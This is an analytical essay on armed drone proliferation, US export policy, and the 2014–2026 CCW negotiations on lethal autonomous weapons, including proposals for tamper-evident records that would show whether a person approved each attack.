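By November 2026, Drone Wars UK listed 54 countries with large reusable armed drones, up from the 48 it reported in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have obtained their first ones from Turkey. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed military drones, presumably because it includes smaller types. Even the lower count includes some doubtful cases, such as Jordan, which has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service.

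Some of these purchases look like part of local arms races. When Turkey agreed to sell TB2s to Morocco, neighbouring Algeria objected loudly and then ordered Turkish drones itself. But Togo and the Maldives have no such rival, and Drone Wars UK suspects that Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan bought theirs for prestige.

### Democracies, autocracies and China's entry

*Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) uses yearly data on countries from 1994 to 2019 to examine what made governments more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. Governments that faced security threats such as terrorism were more likely to pursue them, as were governments seeking status.

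From 1994 to 2010, democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly in how likely they were to pursue or obtain armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. In the earlier article, the same researchers estimated that non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years. They attribute the change to China becoming an exporter. American rules had kept most buyers out of the market, and China then sold mainly to governments that the United States was least willing to supply. Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they first bought.

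The timing supports this explanation, because if autocracies had simply wanted drones more than democracies did, the difference should have appeared before 2011 too. But the earlier period is a weak comparison, because only three countries, all democracies, had armed drones by the end of it. The finding for those years must therefore rest mostly on countries that had tried to get drones but had not yet succeeded.

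The pattern may also have faded since 2019. Turkey's newer customers include Poland, Romania and Croatia as well as military governments in Mali and Burkina Faso. A seller willing to supply almost anyone would reduce the advantage that China gave to autocracies, but it would also speed up the spread of armed drones.

### How Washington loosened the rule

On 24 July 2020, the Trump administration announced that it would stop applying the presumption of denial to drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour. Officials would instead judge each sale on its merits, according to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office. BIS wrote the change into its regulations in January 2021. The Reaper and the older Predator both fly well below the speed threshold.

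Ford (2020), the assistant secretary of state responsible, gave the official account of the change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He described how the United States tried to reform the Missile Technology Control Regime's (MTCR) controls on some drones, then adopted a new national approach to applying them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* reports that major American weapons manufacturers had lobbied for easier exports for years.

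The second change came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. It wanted to make deliveries to foreign partners reliable and American companies more competitive. An official told Reuters that America aimed to become "the premier drone provider" rather than leave the market to Turkish and Chinese competitors. Reuters also reported that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

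Officials therefore explicitly cited competition for sales as a reason for giving up the restraint, which is rare when they loosen limits on weapons. Some analysts want to loosen the limits further. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the 2025 change modest and argues that spreading American missiles and drones to chosen partners is part of the solution.

However, CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after the first change in July 2020. The Trump administration approved Reapers for the UAE later that year, but President Biden paused the sale after taking office. If the missile rule had been the main obstacle, relaxing it should have brought more orders, so price and political objections to particular buyers probably mattered as well.

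### Whether the restraint achieved anything

Two countries deciding whether to sell a drone face a version of the payoff game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sale is worth 2 to a country that sells alone and 1 to each if both sell, and that the spread of drones does 3 units of harm to each country whether one or both sell. If both refuse, each gets 0. If only one sells, it gets −1, so a country does better to refuse when its rival refuses. But if its rival sells, it gets −3 by refusing and −2 by selling, so it does better to sell. This is an assurance game, so both could refuse if each trusts the other to do the same.

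Trust cannot help if the other seller does not mind the harm. A country far from the fighting, with no troops in range of the buyer's drones, may count the harm as zero and sell regardless of what other sellers do. China appears to be close to this position. In 2016, the Obama administration pressed for international standards on drone exports, and 53 countries supported the idea. Smith and Stroud report that the talks failed and that China never agreed to join them.

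Turkey is a member of the MTCR, but membership has not prevented its sales. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, well under the Category I payload limit. The Akinci carries more than a tonne and flies much farther than 300 kilometres, so it appears to exceed both the payload and range limits. Baykar's contract with Saudi Arabia includes joint production, although the guidelines forbid exporting factories for Category I systems. Each member interprets the rules for itself, as the United States did in 2020 and 2025.

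DroneXL argues that export restraint works only if the customer ends up without armed drones, and that every country on its list found a seller. This is a fair account of whether the Gulf states got armed drones, but it omits which drones they got and when. Drone Wars UK noted in *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* (2018) that early Chinese models were cheaper and less powerful than Predators and Reapers. A US military report suggested in 2019 that crashes and poor maintenance had left Iraq with a single working Chinese CH-4. Jordan was so disappointed with its six CH-4s that it put them up for sale.

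The gap has since narrowed. The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) points out that China's Wing Loong 2 and 3 are faster than the Predator and can carry more. But the Predator is an old benchmark, because the United States had already replaced it with the larger Reaper.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE do not seem to regard Chinese and Turkish drones as equal to the American Reaper. Saudi Arabia asked for Reapers in the spring of 2025, about ten years after its first Chinese drones arrived and two years after it ordered Turkish Akincis. The UAE has kept asking for Reapers despite owning Chinese and Turkish drones. Both may partly want closer ties with Washington, but they would be unlikely to keep asking if they thought the substitutes were just as good. American restraint therefore seems to have delayed the spread of the most capable drones to these countries by a decade or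 more, but to have done little to delay armed drones in general.

That delay reduced American influence over how other countries used armed drones. From 2015, American policy required buyers to follow international law and not to use drones for unlawful force against their own people, and the United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition to buyers that broke these terms. Chinese drones came with fewer conditions. The American conditions might not have prevented much harm, but the United States could enforce them only on countries it had supplied.

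Much of the spread would also have happened if the United States had never refused a sale. Few of the African governments that bought TB2s could have afforded a fleet of Reapers. Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,959 military drones bought by 34 African countries since 1980, more than half of them since 2020. China supplied 587 of them. Many of these countries became buyers because cheap drones were available.

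### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Limits on range and payload do not restrict autonomy, which can depend on software. The Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, weighs about 7 kilograms and flies only a few kilometres, so it falls far below the missile thresholds. It is also the weapon most often named as the first to have attacked people without human approval.

A United Nations panel of experts on Libya made the claim in a March 2021 report on fighting a year earlier, in which forces of the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It said operators had programmed these systems to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget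 and find" capability.

The panel did not claim that an autonomous weapon had killed someone, although news reports presented this passage as evidence of the first such killing. The panel described no particular attack by a Kargu-2 and named no one killed by the drone. It also mentioned the Kargu-2 in the same sentence as remotely piloted drones and other loitering munitions, any of which could have caused the casualties. Even a confirmed Kargu-2 strike would not prove that the drone had killed anyone, because it might have hit an empty truck.

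A drone that attacks without a data link may still be hitting a target that a person chose, as Ukraine's drones with terminal guidance do. The panel's word "find" suggests that it meant a drone that searches for its own targets after launch. But a crew can launch a drone that has this mode without using it, and wreckage cannot show which mode was on. STM has said that an operator must confirm the target, though it would have reason to say so whether or not it was true. An autonomous attack on people in Libya is therefore possible but unproven. To prove it, investigators would need the drone's software records or testimony from the crew that launched it.

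### Armed groups

States can agree on export rules with one another, but armed groups get drones from sympathetic governments, the battlefield or ordinary shops. CNAS reports that Iran has exported large numbers of loitering munitions to customers including Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026), the Houthis received 9.1% of Iran's exports of major arms between 2021 and 2025, and Russia received 73%. These shares cover all major arms, including missiles, so they are only a rough guide to drone exports.

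The number of armed groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity. The number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40 over the same period. Kempkey and colleagues cite five drone attacks by cartels in Mexico in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, found that extremists outside war zones were also including drones in their attack plans, partly imitating what they had seen on battlefields.

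Armed groups can also threaten the expensive drones that states buy. On 26 July 2026, the Houthis said they had shot down a Saudi Akinci over Yemen, nine months after the first Saudi crews finished their training. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces claim to have shot down at least four Akincis. In August 2026, satellite images showed two Akincis at an airbase held by Haftar in eastern Libya. His troops had fled from Turkish drones six years earlier.

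Missile export rules were not written for the drones that most armed groups fly. SIPRI notes that no binding agreement specifically covers armed drones and that existing arrangements address only parts of the problem. Refusing to sell a drone like the Reaper can keep it from a buyer, because few companies make one and the buyer would need years of spare parts. A militia that wants terminal guidance needs a hobby drone, a camera and a cheap module like the ones Ukraine uses, and it can copy the software as often as it likes.

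## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Governments have discussed human approval of attacks by autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, as parties to the CCW, the treaty they used to ban blinding lasers. Export rules limit a drone's range and payload but don't cover whether a person approves its attacks. The CCW parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision. After twelve years, they agree on what an autonomous weapon is and on some general principles for using one, but not on whether new rules should be binding.

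### From the first meetings to the failure of 2021

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of government experts then took over. In 2019 the parties agreed on guiding principles, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under these principles, international law applies to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for using them.

The parties hold a review conference every five years. In December 2021, most of them wanted to start negotiating new law, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States had suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, its delegates argued that a non-binding text would clarify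 what international law requires and promote responsible behaviour. Few states liked the idea, and the conference settled for ten more days of talks.

In 2023, the parties gave the experts the more definite task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the main contents of an agreement that might or might not be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group, which met formally for 30 days over the next three years.

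### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Officially, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair had stopped the clock that evening, a diplomatic practice that treats a deadline as not having passed. The meeting actually ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

The report defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to the UN transcript, the chair told delegates that the weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. Unlike the American directive, the Geneva definition therefore covers a drone that can choose its own targets, even if its owner intends operators to choose them.

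Delegates argued over single words in the definition of an autonomous weapon because each could exclude some weapons. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a dispute over whether to include "identify", which would mean that a weapon had to identify targets, as well as select and engage them, to qualify. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the words "with lethal force" in a draft.

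The main phrase in the drafts on the human role was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Germany and Britain were among the states that backed it in May 2025, according to *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025). Delegates describing the adopted text spoke of "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate".

Neither phrase requires human authorisation. At a meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in November, Italy's delegate said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", according to the transcript. Turkey said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander who approved attacks on any tank in a valley for the next hour would be exercising enough control.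 Turkey's reading does not bind the other parties, but the text apparently does not rule it out.

Earlier drafts went further, as the table shows.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets identified by AI** | A person reviews them before an attack | No such requirement |
| **Technical standards** | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | None of the four |
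| **Which law applies** | All international law | International humanitarian law |
| **Ethical considerations** | Included | Left out |
| **Control and human judgement** | Required | Required, to comply with the law |

American and Russian diplomats insisted on many of these cuts and spent nearly 15 hours on the text on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The article relays a report by The Washington Post, which cited documents and three people familiar with the closed-door talks. Austrian and Panamanian delegates also complained publicly about important deletions, but neither country's delegates named the states responsible.

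Removing the clause on reviewing targets matters most for human approval, because it came closest to requiring a person to check each attack. The change in the applicable law could matter outside war, for instance if police or border guards used such weapons in peacetime. Removing the word "predictable" may matter less than it seems, because the chair said the measures for reducing risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also pointed to the July draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. But an army could find it easier to claim that it understands a weapon than to prove that the weapon is reliable.

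The experts left several practical questions open. France listed legal reviews of modified weapons, testing standards, and limits on how far a system may change the terms of its own mission. The first is pressing because Russia and Ukraine can change their drones within weeks. An army at war would probably ignore a rule that required a new legal review for every software update, but if no update needed one, a weapon that had passed its review could later be changed into a different weapon.

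### The November conference

The September text is not binding, and the review conference that opened on 16 November had to decide what to do with it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating one within a year. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that about 100 states supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

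Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates had to continue informally. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that Russia asked for changes to the draft report that Thursday, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

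The Americans were reluctant but less disruptive. They proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had not acted in good faith but that the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept.

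The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

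Both descriptions are fair. The parties used the word "elaborate" in 2021 too, and no treaty followed. This time, however, the group has a deadline, a text to start from and an instruction to address whether the result should be legally binding. The mandate also goes somewhat further than Russia wanted in September, when it favored keeping the group as a forum for discussion. But the group must still work by consensus, so the states that prevented binding negotiations in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

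### Britain, France and Germany

News reports conflict on the positions of the larger European powers. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, listed Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. But it also reported that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. NPR, as relayed by IBTimes UK, listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

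The countries' own statements match neither report exactly. France and Germany were among 39 parties that joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). In the working-paper version, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) wrote that the group was "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", but they referred only to negotiating "an instrument", which might or might not be legally binding.

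A year later, France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would accept whatever could win consensus. In November, it sought support for an agreement with binding and non-binding parts. A reporter could count that as support for binding rules or as opposition to a fully binding treaty. France and Germany backed negotiations, and the claim that they rejected any binding law looks doubtful.

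Britain was more cautious. It did not join the 2025 statement, and in September 2026 it asked only for a new mandate that had "broad support" and would allow progress in the CCW. It did not call for negotiations or a binding treaty.

### Votes in New York and a voluntary declaration

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so supporters of new rules have had more success there. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions and Russia and India among those opposed. A year later it passed another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions and Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. The later resolution set up consultations in New York that also covered ethics, human rights and security risks.

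In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiating an instrument. At least 35 of them are not parties to the CCW, which has 128 parties. Voting yes is also easier in New York than in Geneva, because an Assembly resolution does not oblige a state to change its weapons. The vote total therefore overstates how many governments would sign a strict treaty.

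The United States has promoted a voluntary alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states undertake to test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not require a person to approve each attack. Much of it resembles the Pentagon's directive, so the United States had to change little to comply. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that sentence when it revised the text later in 2023.

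### Reasons for and against binding rules

The Red Cross wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. The ICRC (2026) would limit the rest to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks or missiles. A house can also become a lawful target if soldiers are firing from it, but software may be unable to recognise this because it requires understanding what is happening inside. These rules would ban a border turret that shot intruders without human approval, but would probably allow Phalanx.

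Stop Killer Robots wants binding rules soon. In August 2026, it counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By the end of the September session, the number had risen to 70, a majority of the parties. The campaigners fear that if states wait, so many armies will depend on these weapons that states won't give them up.

American officials prefer to explain how existing law applies. In September 2026, they asked for more time on this and suggested that states share how they carry out their legal duties. They have a point, because some of the draft rules added little to existing law. For example, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) included a ban on attacking civilians with autonomous weapons, which is already illegal with any weapon. But existing law leaves open how much a commander must know about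 a target that software will choose, and sharing national practice may only show that armies have different answers.

Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It thinks autonomous weapons could help armies follow the law and that each state should decide how people control them. In principle, a more accurate weapon could spare civilians. But if each state can choose its own form of control, no state can accuse another of breaking the rule.

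China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2021, it supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In a 2018 paper, it had described its concern as weapons that nobody could stop once started and that could learn beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such weapons, so a ban limited to them would leave China free to build nearly everything it might need.

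India wants the expert talks to continue, and warned against stigmatising new technology or creating competing sets of rules. It also said that states face "different security realities". No major power came much closer in September to citing its rivals. Israel opposed binding rules in November. It had earlier sought a narrower definition of autonomous weapons, which would mean that any future rules covered fewer weapons.

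### Whether the largest programmes resist most

If competition drives these positions, the states with the most to lose from a limit should resist it most. Nobody has a reliable count of autonomous weapons, so the table uses drones and related systems as a rough guide.

| | Signs of a large programme | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | $54 billion request for autonomous warfare | Non-binding guidelines |
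| **Russia** | About two million FPVs made in 2025 | No binding rules |
| **Israel** | Drones sold to 39 countries, and targeting software | No binding rules |
| **Turkey** | Most armed-drone sales since 2018 | Non-binding agreement |
| **South Korea** | Armed turrets on its border | Reportedly a non-binding agreement |
| **China** | Large drone exporter, with many new uncrewed weapons on parade | Open to a new protocol |
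| **Ukraine** | Close to three million FPVs made in 2025 | Supportive of a new protocol or open to one |

Most of these states resisted binding rules, and none of the seven countries that proposed negotiations has a programme near this size, which is the same selection problem that earlier bans had.

China and Ukraine do not fit the pattern. Ukraine might accept limits that also applied to Russia, and it may have little to give up. China may have been open to a protocol partly because it expected others to block it, which would let it look reasonable without giving anything up. Because China takes a narrow view of which weapons to ban, it would also have to give up less if it supported a protocol.

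In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each state prefers joint restraint to joint automation, so each should want a treaty that reliably binds both sides. The payoffs in the race model therefore don't straightforwardly predict resistance to a treaty either. A state that refuses even to negotiate may think its rival would cheat, or it may prefer that both automate because it expects to win. In Geneva, opponents of a treaty mostly said instead that existing law is enough and that the weapons have advantages.

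Russia's obstruction is particularly hard to explain as a fear of being bound, because CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them. Russia could have let others negotiate a protocol and then stayed out, as the United States did with the mine treaty. In the payoff game, a state planning to automate should benefit if its rivals accept limits. But Russia had little reason to expect the United States to join, and a protocol could still damage Russia's reputation or discourage customers from buying its weapons. Its quarrels over observers and unrelated passages suggest that wider hostility to the European Union and to UN procedures also played a part.

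### Proving that a person approved an attack

A rule that a person must approve each attack would be hard to enforce even if every major power accepted it. Neither a drone nor its wreckage shows whether anyone approved its attack, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya. The army that launched the weapon usually has the best evidence, and it also has the most reason to hide a violation.

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a partial solution in 2013. Armies would keep a record of each attack and would be unable to change these records secretly. When an operator approved a target, her console could save what she saw, the time and her identity. A program would then compute a hash from the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Each new hash would also depend on the previous record's hash, so anyone who changed an old record would have to change every later hash too.

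The army sends its latest hash to an international body every evening. The hash reveals nothing useful to an enemy, but it commits the army to what it recorded that day. If the other side later disputes a strike, the army hands over the record of that strike, and inspectors check whether it matches the hash. The records stay on the ground, so they survive when the drone explodes.

Inspectors would not need to read every record. If an army made 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without approval, inspectors who checked the records of 60 attacks chosen at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 50. If only 10 lacked approval, the chance would fall to 46%. The inspectors would need their own list of attacks to choose from, which the side under attack could partly provide.

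In this scheme, a hash shows whether anyone changed a record later, but not whether the record was true to begin with. An army could program its consoles to approve every target automatically and enter a soldier's name each time. Crude cheating might show, because an officer who appeared to approve 400 attacks in an hour would have had only nine seconds for each. But an army willing to invent approvals could also spread them among 50 invented officers.

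Sealed hardware with a fingerprint reader would make false approvals harder, if both sides trusted whoever built it. An army could also fly some drones with no recorder. Inspectors might catch this by matching serial numbers on wreckage to the records. That could work for a few hundred large drones, but Ukraine makes FPV drones by the million, and soldiers often modify them in small workshops.

An accurate record can show how long an officer had to review a target and how many targets she rejected, but not whether she thought about them. It would at least expose 20-second reviews like those that Israeli officers described. An army could use the same information to improve its own checks without showing it to a rival.

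The September text gives this approach little support. Such records would provide traceability, one of the standards that the experts cut. Turkey also stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Hashes would not require such sharing, but establishing trust in the console that produces them might.

### A treaty without the main military powers

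Supporters of binding rules could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as states did to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch recommended this after the 2021 conference failed. Russia could not block such a process. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

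Some supporters of negotiations would still rather keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate but warned in September that splitting the talks between several forums could deepen divisions. South Korea wants all the major states involved. Russia also called other forums counterproductive, though it has reason to prefer the CCW, where it has a veto.

Panama raised Article 8 of the CCW as a possible middle way. It lets any party propose a new protocol and a majority of parties call a conference to consider it. A majority would be 65 states, and 70 had already backed negotiations by September. But CCW conferences have adopted protocols by consensus, so a single state could still block a new one.

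A treaty outside the CCW would attract mostly states that do not fear a rival who stays out. In the payoff game, if the accident cost *c* is 1.5, a state whose rival automates gets 0 by holding back and 0.5 by automating, so it has reason not to join a treaty that its rival rejects. If *c* is above 2, the state holds back anyway and the treaty changes little. Poland and Finland, which left the mine treaty because of Russia, would be unlikely to accept a limit on autonomous weapons that Russia refused.

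The treaty could still affect states outside it by increasing the disadvantages of using autonomous weapons. Members could refuse to sell parts for them, host them or fight alongside them. If *c* is 0.8 for both rivals and this pressure raises it by 0.4 for each, their prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and restraint becomes possible if they trust each other. The pressure would work better on the United States, which needs allies' bases, than on Russia, but US allies would have to risk a quarrel with the country that protects them.

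Another option is a treaty that takes effect only once named rivals have joined. A state could sign without having to restrain itself alone, which removes much of the danger in an assurance game. But the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests works this way and has still not taken effect, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.
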